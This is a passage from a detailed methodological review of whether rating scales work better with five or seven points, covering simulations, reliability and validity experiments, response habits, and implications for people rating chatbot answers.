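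Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025) simulated both possibilities in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*. They treated visual analogue scales, which are lines or sliders on which people can mark any position, as scales with about 100 categories. For each simulated person, they drew a true score from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1, added error, and divided the result into categories at evenly spaced boundaries between −2 and 2. They then calculated the rank correlation between true scores and ratings, using either one item or the average of three.

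When the error was the same on every scale, the correlation rose most steeply up to about four to six categories and levelled off between five and ten. Increasing the number of categories to 100 brought no real benefit but did no harm.

Sun and colleagues then made the error grow in proportion to the number of categories. They tested three rates, in which each category added 0.025, 0.05 or 0.1 to the standard deviation of the error. At the slowest rate, the standard deviation was 0.05 with two categories and 0.5 with twenty. The best number of categories was seven at the slowest rate, five at the middle rate and four at the fastest. Averaging three items improved the correlations but did not change the best number of categories at any rate.

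The rounding model reproduces this pattern. If the error has standard deviation σ, a judgement has a reliability of 1/(1 + σ²) before rounding. Multiplying this by the share of variance that survives rounding gives the squared correlation between true score and rating. With Max's best placement, the results are:

| Growth of error | Error SD, five points | Error SD, seven points | Four points | Five points | Seven points |
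|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Medium | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Fast | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

In every row, the standard deviation of the error is 40% larger with seven points than with five, so the error variance almost doubles. Seven points still do better in the first row because the error there is so small. With five points, judgements in that row have a reliability of 0.985 before rounding, and rounding distorts them more than error does. In the last row, the corresponding reliability is 0.80, and the harm from the extra error far outweighs the benefit of finer categories.

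For ordinary raters, a much smaller increase in error would reverse the choice. The earlier limits on extra error variance were 8% for raters with a reliability of 0.50 and 20% for raters with a reliability of 0.80. These correspond to increases of only about 4% and 9% in the standard deviation of the error, far below the 40% that Sun and colleagues assumed.

The authors recognize that the optima depend on how they made the error grow, and would change with other patterns. They still think constant error is unrealistic, and explain why by asking whether someone who can reliably tell a 1 from a 2 on a five-point scale could do so equally well on a 20-point scale. The person probably couldn't, but that doesn't prove that the error grows. Between −2 and 2, categories are 0.8 wide on a five-point scale and 0.2 wide on a 20-point scale. Someone whose judgement varies by 0.3 will therefore confuse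 neighbouring categories much more often on the longer scale, even though their judgement is no worse. Each confusion also matters less, because the categories are closer together.

A stronger argument is that a longer scale may make the judgement itself worse. Sun and colleagues suggest that people may feel overwhelmed by the choices, or get tired and repeat the same answer. These problems seem more likely with 100 options than with seven. A straight line drawn from two categories to twenty may therefore exaggerate the difference between five and seven.

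Lewis and Sauro quote an apparently opposite view from the psychometrician Jum Nunnally, who wrote in 1978 that error variance grows with the number of scale points but true-score variance grows faster. Part of the disagreement is about units. Nunnally was describing the variance of scores, and a scale from 1 to 7 covers 1.5 times the distance of a scale from 1 to 5. If raters stretched their ratings to fit, both kinds of variance would be 2.25 times as large and reliability would stay the same. Sun and colleagues measure error against a fixed spread of true scores, so stretching does not affect their measure. For reliability to improve as Nunnally claimed, raters must still use the extra options well enough for true-score variance to grow faster than error variance.

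A simulation can use either assumption, and each leads to a different recommendation. Choosing between the assumptions requires data from people who rate the same things on scales of different lengths, with samples large enough to detect a change of a few percent in the typical error.

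## Experiments that vary the number of options on a questionnaire

Researchers test scale length on real people in one of two ways. In the first, everyone answers several versions of a questionnaire, which allows a precise comparison, but people may remember their earlier answers or get bored. In the second, researchers randomly assign each person to one version, which avoids these problems but makes small differences hard to detect because the groups also differ by chance. Nearly all of these experiments use self-report and measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha or by repeating the questionnaire later.

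### Why the early studies disagreed

Matell and Jacoby reported the main early finding of no effect in 1971, after comparing scales with 2 to 19 categories. According to Preston and Colman, they concluded that neither reliability nor validity depended on the number of categories. Their results implied that a researcher could merge the categories of a longer scale into two or three without losing reliability or validity. In *The Relation Between Item Format and the Structure of the Eysenck Personality Inventory*, Velicer and Stevenson (1978) cite three other studies in which reliability generally did not depend on the number of categories, and two in which it rose with the number.

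As in the simulations, the reliability lost by offering fewer options can be hard to see when a questionnaire is long. If people's unrounded answers to any two items correlate at 0.40, a 40-item questionnaire has an alpha of 0.93 with two options and 0.96 with either five or seven.

The spread of opinion among respondents also affects whether extra categories improve reliability. Masters (1974), in *The Relationship Between Number of Response Categories and Reliability of Likert-Type Questionnaires*, gave graduate students two questionnaires with two to seven categories. Adding categories raised alpha when total scores varied little on a scale with few categories, but seemed to make no difference when opinion was widely divided.

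Rounding can explain this. Suppose opinions range from 0 to 100, centred on 50, and people round them to categories of equal width. If the opinions have a standard deviation of 25, the squared correlation between opinion and rating is 0.92 with five categories and 0.95 with seven. If the standard deviation is 10, the squared correlations are 0.75 and 0.85, because almost everyone falls into the middle three of the five categories.

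Velicer and Stevenson suspected another cause, that extra options can change what a questionnaire measures. They had 77 students take a 57-item personality inventory twice, a week apart, once with two options per item and once with seven. The two-option answers fell into two groups of related items, which accounted for 18% of the variance, and the seven-option answers fell into six groups, which accounted for 46%. If the number of options changes how the items group together, comparing the alphas of the original scales can mislead. This is less of a worry for five and seven points. Preston and Colman found no significant differences in the correlations between their items across 11 scale lengths.

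### Eleven scales for the same restaurant

In Preston and Colman's experiment, 149 people, mostly undergraduates, rated a shop or restaurant they had visited. They rated five aspects of it, such as promptness and individual attention, on every scale length from 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person received the scales in a different random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again. They also scored each scale from 0 to 100 for how quick it was to use and how well it let them express their feelings.

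| Options | Test-retest | Alpha | Quick to use | Expresses feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 85.5 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 84.5 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 77.8 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

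None of the differences in alpha was statistically significant. The test-retest reliability of the five-point scale did not differ significantly from that of any other scale, even the two-point one. However, Preston and Colman compared the test-retest correlations using a test that assumes each comes from different people. The same people supplied them all, and a test that allowed for this would be more sensitive. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that five and seven points are equally reliable.

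The sizes of the differences are more informative, and they are close to what rounding would produce. If the 101-point scale's alpha of 0.85 is the reliability of unrounded judgements, rounding should reduce it to about 0.83 with five categories and 0.84 with seven. Preston and Colman found 0.82 and 0.85. Reliability was high throughout, partly because opinions of the businesses varied widely. A third of the respondents gave their shop or restaurant an overall score above 80 out of 100, and another third gave it 25 or less.

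Scores from the five-point and seven-point scales correlated at 0.96 within one sitting, which is higher than either scale's correlation with itself a week or more later. Respondents' memory of their earlier answers may have raised the correlation within a sitting, but the difference also suggests that changes of mood or opinion between sittings affected the scores more than the choice between five and seven points did.

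People also seem to treat a seven-point scale as a stretched five-point scale. Colman and colleagues used their data to derive an equation that converts a five-point rating to a seven-point one by multiplying it by 1.47 and subtracting 0.40. An exact stretch, which turns 1 into 1 and 5 into 7, would multiply by 1.50 and subtract 0.50.

Preston and Colman concluded that their findings gave some support to seven-point scales, but that the popularity of five-point scales "seems to be less justified". Their data are stronger evidence against scales with two, three or four points, which did worst on nearly every measure, than against five-point scales. Preston and Colman also advised using five points, or even three, when people answer under time pressure, because respondents found these scales quick and easy. However, respondents rated five-point scales only 1.6 points out of 100 higher than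 seven-point scales on "quick to use", and they rated seven-point scales 5.3 points higher for expressing feelings. Both differences were statistically significant.

### Experiments with random assignment

The strongest evidence against five-point scales comes from Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* They randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to versions of a personality questionnaire with 2 to 11 options or a visual analogue scale. Scores were less precise with two to five options, and using more than six did not improve precision further.

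*Strongly agree* (2019), a University at Buffalo news release, reports that participants completed the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items on five personality traits. Each group completed it twice, with neighbouring scale lengths. One group used two and three options, another four and five, another six and seven, and so on. Because different groups used the five-option and six-option scales, the drop in precision from six options to five may partly reflect a difference between the groups. If the group that used six and seven options happened to answer more consistently, both of those scales would have looked more precise.

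Simms recommends six options, partly because an even number removes the middle one. He thinks people who are unsure, indifferent or lazy choose the middle option for reasons unrelated to the trait, which adds noise. This argument favours six options over five, but it gives no reason to prefer seven over five, since both have a middle option.

Other experiments found smaller effects or none:

- *An Evaluation of the Number of Response Options for Scales in Psychology*, a thesis from the University of Houston, compared five and seven points directly. Undergraduates completed the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale with one or the other, and the number of options did not affect reliability.
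- Weng, in another paper from 2004, reported an experiment with 1,247 students who used three to nine categories. Some versions had a label for every category and others had labels only at the ends. Scales with few categories tended to be less reliable, especially on retest, and full labels tended to improve test-retest reliability.
- Hamby (2015), in *An Examination Of The Relationships Between Response Scale Length, Label Format, Reliability, And Validity*, randomly assigned 893 people to one of six formats for six questionnaires. Seven points were more reliable than five among people with a college education, but not among the others.

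A pilot meta-analysis had led Hamby to expect that extra options would improve reliability more when every option has a label. Labels did change the effect of scale length in the experiment, but not in the way Hamby expected, and Hamby suggests that the sample may be the reason. The result for education also needs replication, because dividing 893 people among six formats leaves only about 150 in each, and fewer at each level of education.

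*Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales*, which covers questionnaires for patients, describes a statistical analysis of a large set of health items that found four to six options to be best. When items had more than six options, the analysts typically had to merge two or more of them to make their model fit.

Chance alone could produce much of this disagreement. The standard error of ln(1 − alpha) is approximately √(2k/((k − 1)(n − 2))) for k items and n people. Each group in the Simms experiment would have had about 226 people if the groups were equal, and each trait had about nine items. With a true alpha of 0.80, two such groups could easily differ by 0.05 even if scale length had no effect. In the simulation by Yang and colleagues, going from five points to seven raised the reliability of an 11-item questionnaire from 0.840 to 0.848. An experiment would need about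 13,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. These studies can therefore rule out a large advantage for seven points, but a null result in one of them is almost no evidence against an advantage of 0.01.

### Ordinal alpha

Two recent papers examined where the differences in alpha come from. *How Does the Number of Response Options Impact the Psychometric Properties* (Donnellan and Rakhshani, 2023) reports three experiments with the Rosenberg scale, on samples of 739, 2,358 and 1,461 people. Alpha was lowest with two options. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter for the BFI-2?* (Rakhshani, Donnellan and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of a newer version of the Big Five Inventory on samples of 893 and 1,213 people from a market research company. Alpha was generally lower with fewer options. But in both papers, these differences largely or completely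 disappeared when the researchers calculated ordinal alpha.

Ordinary alpha uses the correlations between the ratings, which rounding has already weakened. Ordinal alpha estimates what the correlations would have been without rounding:

1. Assume that behind each item lies a normally distributed judgement, and that people choose an option according to where their judgement falls.
2. Use the share of people who chose each option to estimate the boundaries between the options. If 16% chose the lowest one, for example, its upper boundary is one standard deviation below the mean.
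3. For each pair of items, count how many people chose each combination of options. Find the correlation between the two judgements that best reproduces those counts.
4. Put the estimated correlations into the formula for alpha.

Suppose a questionnaire has ten items and people's judgements on any two of them correlate at 0.40. With well-placed categories, the results would be:

| Categories | Correlation between ratings | Alpha | Ordinal alpha |
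|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Ordinal alpha is the same in every row because the judgements are the same, but the scores may not be equally reliable. A researcher who adds up ratings from 1 to 5 is adding rounded numbers. Ordinary alpha is the better guide to the reliability of that total, since calculating a higher coefficient doesn't restore the information lost in rounding.

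The comparison does help to show whether people make more errors when they have more options, which simulations left open. If they did, their judgements would be less consistent on longer scales and ordinal alpha would fall. Sun and colleagues assumed that the standard deviation of error was 40% larger for seven points. In the ten-item example, this would lower ordinal alpha from 0.87 to 0.77, a drop that experiments of this size should reveal. Similar values of ordinal alpha across scale lengths are therefore good evidence against such a steep rise in error.

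A small rise in error variance is harder to rule out. An 8% rise would cancel the advantage of seven points for raters with a reliability of 0.50, but it would lower ordinal alpha in the example only from 0.870 to 0.861. The method also assumes that judgements are normally distributed.

Rakhshani and colleagues conclude that there are few psychometric reasons to prefer five, six or seven points for personality items. Donnellan and Rakhshani recommend at least four options for the Rosenberg scale and favour five. This is reasonable for questionnaires with ten or more items, since rounding does so little harm.

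### A large gain among Taiwanese pupils

After their simulation, Yang and colleagues found a much larger difference in a study of 3,434 junior high school pupils in Taiwan. The pupils took a computerized test of career interests, with ten items for each of six kinds of work, and answered by moving an icon along a scale. Different classes used different formats, but one group of 371 pupils answered the same items on five-, seven- and nine-point scales in a single session.

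The table sets their results beside the other direct comparisons with published figures, including Pemberton's study of students' opinions about legislation.

| Study | Measure | Five points | Seven points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pemberton | Test-retest, different students | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| Preston and Colman | Test-retest, same people | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Preston and Colman | Alpha, same people | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
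| Yang and colleagues | Realistic (practical) interests | 0.626 | 0.729 | 0.103 |
| | Investigative | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.080 |
| | Artistic | 0.694 | 0.785 | 0.091 |
| | Social | 0.706 | 0.801 | 0.095 |
| | Enterprising | 0.773 | 0.835 | 0.062 |
| | Conventional (clerical) | 0.803 | 0.853 | 0.050 |

Reliability rose by an average of 0.08 among the pupils, about ten times the gain of 0.008 in the simulation for a test of similar length. The average reliability of a single item, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, rose from 0.21 to 0.29, or by about 40%. In the rounding model, going from five points to seven raises single-item reliability by about 4%, and removing rounding would raise it by only 9%.

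The results for finer scales also suggest that rounding was not the only factor. Average reliability stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 for scales with 9 to 20 points, then rose to 0.87 with 101 points and 0.88 with a continuous line. In the simulation, replacing a 20-point scale with a continuous line raised reliability by only 0.001.

Practice is one possible cause of the gain. Yang and colleagues do not report varying the order of the three scales. If pupils started with five points and finished with nine, they had already considered every item once when they reached the seven-point scale. By then they may have understood the items better, or settled on a simpler view of what they liked, and so answered more consistently. Preston and Colman randomised the order, which prevented practice from favouring any one scale length, and the gain in their experiment was much smaller.

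The method of estimating reliability could also have contributed. Yang and colleagues did not calculate alpha. They used a statistical model to estimate each pupil's level of interest and the standard error of that estimate, then calculated:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error / variance of the estimated interests)

The standard errors are correct only if pupils respond as the model assumes, with answers spread in a particular way along a continuous line. The simulated pupils did, because the same model generated their answers, but real pupils may not. If the model describes five-point answers less well than seven-point answers, the estimates for the two scales could differ even if the pupils were equally consistent on both. Calculating ordinary alphas for the same data, or holding a second session some weeks later, would help to show whether a difference came from the model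 or from the pupils.

Consistent answering habits are a third possible explanation. The right-hand side of the scale always meant greater interest, so the model would count a habit of pushing the icon to the right as interest. Such habits may affect answers more on a longer scale. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that scales with many options may be more prone to extreme or agreeable answers, and that they did not examine this.

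Seven points may also have let the pupils express their interests better. The design can't separate this explanation from the others, so the gain of 0.08 is a poor guide to what other people would gain.

The same doubt applies to the study's best-known figure, 7.6 options. Yang and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the average reliabilities and found that the gains slowed at that point. They tested only two shorter scales, with five and seven options. A line through those two results reaches 0.83 at 7.6 options, and 0.83 is roughly the average for scales with nine to twenty options. The figure of 7.6 therefore depends almost entirely on the increase in reliability from five to seven options among the 371 pupils, and it is wrong if practice or habit inflated that increase.

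### Many people judging the same thing

None of these experiments measured whether different people agree about the same object. Even in Preston and Colman's study, where people rated a shop or restaurant rather than themselves, each person chose their own. A high rating could therefore reflect a generous respondent rather than good service, and that generosity could persist until the retest.

A longer scale could therefore improve the reliability of a questionnaire without helping raters. Suppose the variance of a five-point answer consists of 0.2 from the trait, 0.1 from a habit of choosing high options and 0.7 from error. A questionnaire with ten such items would have an alpha of 0.81. If using seven points doubled the variance from habit and, after adjusting for the longer scale, changed nothing else, alpha would rise to 0.85, although the answers would contain no more information about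 the trait.

Suppose people rate chatbot answers with the same habits and the same amount of error, and that real differences in quality contribute 0.2 to the variance. If a different person rates each answer, the reliability of a single rating falls from 0.20 with five points to 0.18 with seven, because differences in raters' generosity now count as error. If everyone rates all the answers, those differences cancel out and reliability is 0.22 on both scales.

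## Whether the extra reliability improves validity

Some of the extra reliability of longer scales may come from respondents' habits, such as favouring high numbers, rather than from better measurement. To test this, some researchers compare scores with a fact they can check, such as a person's height. Others ask the same questions on several scales and use a statistical model to separate opinions from answering habits.

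### How habits pass for reliability

Some people agree with most statements regardless of content. Others favour the ends of a scale or stay close to the middle. These habits are a source of method variance. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage*, a paper on measuring job satisfaction, cites an estimate that such habits account for up to 25% of the variance in scores.

These habits can affect scores more when a scale has more options. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who agrees ticks the same box. On a five-point scale, two people with the same favourable opinion may choose 4 and 5, which are a quarter of the scale apart. On a seven-point scale they may choose 5 and 7, a third of the scale apart. If they do this on every item, the gap raises alpha just as a real difference in opinion would.

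Response habits can also make a questionnaire look more valid than it is when the criterion is another questionnaire. Van Bebber and colleagues found that distress scores correlated more strongly with a burnout questionnaire when they scored distress in five categories instead of three. The finer scoring may be more valid, but the burnout questionnaire had seven options per item, and Van Bebber and colleagues point out that both sets of scores could reflect the same tendency to choose extreme answers.

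### A questionnaire about height

Psychologists at Masaryk University in Czechia avoided this problem by writing a questionnaire about something people already know. The Height Inventory measures height indirectly. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "A lot of trousers are too short for me" and "I could play a dwarf", and the researchers compare the total with the height each person reports, which is almost perfectly accurate. *Researching response-scale format effects in questionnaires* (Cígler, Ježek and Rečka, 2024) gives a reliability of about 0.90 for the eleven-item short version and a correlation with height of about 0.85.

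Hubatka, Cígler and Elek (2026), in *Spurious Reliability Increase?*, had 846 people answer the inventory and a questionnaire about autonomy, each with two, six and ten options per item. Reliability was lower with two options than with six or ten, slightly for height and more for autonomy. The correlation with height did not change significantly. Hubatka and colleagues concluded that the extra reliability may be spurious, because it may come from consistent answering habits.

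Suppose, for example, that 72% of the variance in two-option scores comes from height, 16% from other consistent differences between people and 12% from random error. Reliability is then 0.88, and the correlation with height is √0.72, or 0.85. If six options reduce error to 10% but increase the other consistent differences to 18%, reliability rises to 0.90 and the correlation stays at 0.85.

The lack of a change in the correlation rules out a large improvement in validity, but not a small one. Even if the rise in reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 came entirely from measuring height better, the correlation would increase only from 0.85 to 0.86. An experiment with 846 people would usually miss a difference that small.

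Cígler and colleagues found more direct evidence of habits in the same data. After they took height into account, the six-option and ten-option scores still correlated, and more strongly with each other than with the two-option scores. People seem to have carried a habit from one of the longer scales to the other, which Cígler and colleagues suggest was agreeing or choosing extremes. Choosing extremes seems more likely, because six of the eleven items are reversed, so agreeing with everything largely cancels out. Rounding may also contribute, because a two-option scale records every difference between people more roughly, including real ones that have little to do with height, such as having long legs.

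None of this compares five points with seven. Reliability was about the same with six options as with ten, so if growing method variance raised it, that must have happened mostly between two and six. The same group came closer in *Do visual analogue scales perform better than Likert-type scales?* (Šragová, Cígler and colleagues, 2024), in which 980 people answered the inventory on both a five-point scale and a slider. The slider took 16% longer, and scores correlated with height at 0.91 for men and 0.90 for women in both formats. Since replacing five points with a continuous line didn't noticeably improve the measurement of height, replacing them with seven probably wouldn't either.

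These results apply to totals of eleven items, and a single rating can gain more from finer categories. INPSY's *How do questionnaires measure?* (2026), the institute's account of its own group's research, suggests adding questions instead of options, since yes-or-no questions are quick to answer. More questions reduce random error, but the respondent's habits still affect the total. For chatbot answers, adding raters would help more, because different raters have different habits.

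### Separating opinions from habits

Most things that people rate have no equivalent of a tape measure. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to study validity without one, by measuring several attributes (traits) with several formats (methods). Researchers call this a multitrait-multimethod design. Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009), in *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*, applied a later version of it to the European Social Survey, in which interviewers visit people at home across Europe. It works as follows:

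1. Ask everyone about three related opinions, using one format. For example, people say whether immigration is bad for the economy, for cultural life and for the country as a place to live.
2. Divide people into groups at random. About an hour later, ask each group the same three questions in a different format.
3. Calculate the correlations between all the answers.
4. Find the amounts of opinion, habit and random error that best reproduce those correlations.

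The model has two equations:

answer = r × consistent part + random error

consistent part = v × opinion + m × habit

All the variables except the random error have a variance of 1. Reliability is r², the share of the variance in answers that is consistent. Validity is v², the share of the consistent part that comes from the opinion. The rest, m² = 1 − v², comes from the habit. Validity here differs from criterion validity because the model doesn't use an outside criterion. Multiplying reliability by validity gives what Revilla and colleagues call quality, the share of the variance in answers that comes from the opinion.

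The correlations reveal habits because a habit affects all the answers that a person gives in the same format. Suppose that people's true opinions on two questions correlate at 0.40. With the average estimates that Revilla and colleagues obtained for five-point and seven-point scales, the model predicts these correlations:

| Pair of answers | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same question, one answer on each scale | 0.46 |
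| Different questions, one answer on each scale | 0.18 |
| Different questions, both on five points | 0.39 |
| Different questions, both on seven points | 0.48 |

Dividing 0.18 by 0.46 recovers the true correlation of 0.40. When both answers are on the same scale, the correlation is much higher than 0.18, mostly because of shared habits. Revilla and colleagues calculate that these habits contribute 0.18 of the 0.39 correlation on five-point scales and 0.32 of the 0.48 correlation on seven-point scales.

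In this example, the ten items correlate at 0.39 on the five-point scale, which gives an alpha of 0.86, and at 0.48 on the seven-point scale, which gives an alpha of 0.90. A researcher who looked only at alpha would prefer the seven-point scale, even though its answers contain less information about people's opinions. The same could happen to a team whose raters score each chatbot answer for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity on the same scale. The three scores may correlate strongly because the attributes go together, or because each rater uses the scale in their own way.

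### Five, seven and eleven points in the European Social Survey

Revilla and colleagues analysed four experiments from 2006 and 2007, with more than 45,000 people in 23 countries. All of the scales they compared asked whether people agreed or disagreed with a statement. On average, reliability was the same at every length, but validity was much lower with seven or eleven points than with five:

| Points | Reliability | Validity | Quality |
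|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.533 |
| 7 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.394 |
| 11 | 0.709 | 0.531 | 0.383 |

In 82% of the comparisons within countries, quality fell as scales got longer. Revilla and colleagues explain that people interpret the options in personal ways and that more options allow more interpretations. They recommend using no more than five options for agree-disagree questions.

An earlier multitrait-multimethod study had a similar result. In 1994, Chang compared four-point and six-point scales and found that habits made up a larger share of the variance with six points. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites this as evidence that the longer scale was worse. Neither scale has a middle option, so a middle option can't explain the difference.

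However, the European experiments changed more than the number of options. Nearly all the five-point scales were laid out vertically, with a label for every option. The seven-point and eleven-point scales were horizontal, with labels only at the ends. Revilla and colleagues acknowledge that labels could account for the entire difference in quality, though they doubt it. Using an estimate from earlier research, they calculate that labelling all seven points would raise quality from 0.394 to 0.424, well below 0.533.

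The seven-point and eleven-point scales had the same layout and labelling, and the four extra options lowered quality by only 0.011, which was not statistically significant. Most of the fall in quality came between five and seven points, where the labels and layout changed too. Revilla and colleagues take this to mean that seven options are already too many, but the pattern fits an effect of labels or layout at least as well.

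Evidence on labels is mixed. *The Length and Verbal Labels Do Not Matter*, a conference abstract by the Masaryk group, reports an experiment in which 1,044 people answered the Height Inventory on five-point scales. Removing the inner labels barely affected the correlation with height. This result makes labels a less likely explanation, although people's habits may depend more on labels when they answer political questions.

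The earlier question may also have favoured five points in some experiments. The model assumes that a person's habit on one format is unrelated to their habit on another. If the formats are alike, a habit may carry over, and the model's estimate of the opinion will include it. The residual correlation between six-option and ten-option height scores suggests that habits carry over. The table shows average quality by topic and by the format people had used an hour before.

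| Topic | Earlier format | Five | Seven | Eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of immigration | 11 points, ends labelled | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Immigration policy | 4 points, all labelled | 0.50 | 0.46 | – |
| Openness to the future | 5 points, all labelled | 0.60 | – | 0.49 |
| Feelings about life | 5 points, all labelled | 0.58 and 0.54 | 0.42 | – |

For the last two topics, some people answered the same five-point question twice. Their habits would carry over almost completely, and they might also remember their answers, so the five-point scale probably looks better there than it should. The best evidence for the five-point scale comes from the experiment on the effects of immigration, where it did best, 0.14 ahead of the seven-point scale, even though the earlier scale was more like the longer ones. On immigration policy, where the earlier scale had a label for every option, the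 advantage was only 0.04.

The results may also depend on the agree-disagree format. Someone could disagree that immigration is "bad" for the economy because they think it is good, or because they think it is extremely bad and the word is too mild. Item-specific questions instead ask directly how good or bad the effect is. Revilla and colleagues cite research in which item-specific questions had about 20% higher quality, and they expect extra options to improve them. "How helpful is this answer?" is item-specific, so their recommendation of five points doesn't automatically apply to it. It does apply to the statement "The answer is helpful" with options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", though a team would do well to avoid that format.

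### Evidence for longer scales

Alwin and Krosnick (1991) had earlier argued for seven points in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*. They reasoned that people distinguish weak, moderate and strong feelings on each side of an issue, which makes seven options when a neutral position is added. If a scale has fewer options, people whose feelings fall between two of them may choose at random. With many more than seven, the meaning of each option becomes unclear.

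They tested this on 96 questions from American surveys that had interviewed the same people three times. Three interviews make it possible to separate random error from real changes of mind. If opinions change gradually, the correlation between two interviews is the reliability of the question multiplied by the stability of the true opinion, and stability from the first interview to the third is the product of the two shorter stabilities. It follows that:

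reliability = (correlation of interviews 1 and 2 × correlation of interviews 2 and 3) / correlation of interviews 1 and 3

For example, if neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.40 and the first and third at 0.32, reliability is 0.16/0.32, or 0.50.

Among the rating scales, reliability generally rose with the number of points from three upwards, and was about the same for seven and nine. However, five-point scales did not fit the trend, and two-point questions were unexpectedly reliable. Agree-disagree questions with two and five points did not differ significantly in reliability. The topic of a question also mattered, and Alwin and Krosnick warn that they could not fully separate its effect from the scale's.

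The topic of the questions may also explain the large effect of labels. Seven-point questions had an average reliability of 0.78 when every option had a label and 0.57 when only the ends did. But the five fully labelled questions appear to be the ones that asked whether people considered themselves liberal or conservative. The other eight were mostly about policies, on which people may have less settled opinions.

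This method also can't separate an opinion from a stable habit of answering in a certain way. Revilla and colleagues cite evidence that the tendency to agree lasts for years. If someone favours high numbers in all three interviews, the formula counts that as part of the person's true attitude. Alwin and Krosnick themselves write that it would be "a grave error to infer validity from reliability". Their results are therefore compatible with the European survey, where seven-point answers were just as consistent as five-point answers but less valid.

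Other research did measure validity and still favoured longer scales. Alwin and Krosnick describe a 1984 study by Andrews in which validity tended to increase with the number of options and method variance did not clearly rise. They caution that some of the longer scales in that study asked for facts, such as how many days a month people did something. Sleegers, in *Response Options*, lists a 1997 comparison by Alwin that favoured eleven points over seven.

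In 2008, Krosnick and Tahk offered a way to reconcile some of these results. They advised five points for one-directional questions, which run from none of something to a lot of it, and seven for two-directional questions, which run between opposites with a neutral point in the middle. Gehlbach and Brinkworth gave the same advice in 2011, according to Sleegers. Researchscape's *The case for 5 point unipolar scales* reports that when clients submit questionnaires with one-directional scales of several lengths, one of the survey firm's first revisions is to change them all to five points.

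The advice makes sense if people need about three grades on each side of a neutral point. On a five-point scale from "terrible" to "excellent", a rater who likes an answer has only two favourable options. On a five-point scale from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful", the same rater has four options above the bottom one. Five points therefore suit rating a single answer for helpfulness, while seven are more suitable for judging which of two answers is better and by how much.

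Hancock and Klockars found in 1991 that ratings on nine-point scales tracked the objective values of the things people rated more closely than ratings on five-point scales did. Their study resembles model evaluation more than most of the other evidence does, because people were judging things outside themselves and the researchers knew the right answers. Rounding alone would produce an advantage of this kind. If rounding were the only difference, moving from five points to seven would give about two-thirds of the gain from moving to nine, raising a correlation of 0.60 by about 0.01.

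*Response Interpolation and Scale Sensitivity* (Finstad, 2010) describes a 1993 study by Diefenbach, Weinstein and O'Reilly that used people's own rankings as the criterion. Participants ranked twelve health risks and then rated them on scales of different lengths. The seven-point scale did best overall. People liked the five-point scale significantly less, and it was slightly worse at reproducing the rankings. One likely reason for the worse match is that fewer options force more ties. Spreading twelve risks as evenly as possible over five options leaves 9 of the 66 pairs tied, compared with 5 pairs over seven options. But the rankings were also opinions, so matching them shows only that a scale records what people think.

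### Answers between the points

Finstad, an engineer at Intel, noticed that people testing software sometimes answered "3.5" or "between 3 and 4" on a five-point scale. To see whether seven points would prevent this, Finstad had 172 employees test one of two programs and then answer aloud the ten items of the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. One group used the questionnaire's usual five-point scale and the other used a seven-point version.

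| Scale | People | In-between answers | People who gave any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 88 | 22 of 880 | 11 |
| Seven points | 84 | 0 of 840 | 0 |

Finstad concluded that five-point scales are not sensitive enough and recommended seven. The difference is statistically significant, but the five-point group had tested a program for managing staff and the seven-point group had tested one for purchasing, so the programs or their users may have differed in some relevant way. The participants also spoke their answers, whereas people who click buttons can't answer between the points.

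In-between answers are also a poor measure of how much information a scale loses. If each of the 22 answers lost half a point, the average squared error over all 880 would be 0.006. When ratings have a standard deviation of one point, that is 0.6% of their variance, whereas rounding to five categories loses about 8%. Most people evidently round without mentioning it, including on a seven-point scale.

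Finstad had no independent measure of how usable the programs were, so the experiment can't show whether seven-point answers were more accurate. The method can still show where a scale is too coarse. Finstad suggests having people answer aloud in a pilot test and counting the in-between answers. If raters of chatbot answers keep asking for 4.5, the team needs another option near the top of the scale.

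## Raters judging people, pictures and sound

Psychiatrists who rate the same interview, and panels who rate the same video, do much the same job as people who score chatbot answers. Psychiatrists and video engineers have both tested scales of different lengths.

### Early studies of agreement between raters

Symonds's 1924 advice to use seven categories was about agreement between raters. Champney and Marshall argued for finer scales when raters are trained. The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because training should make raters more reliable, and Symonds's rule requires more categories as reliability rises.

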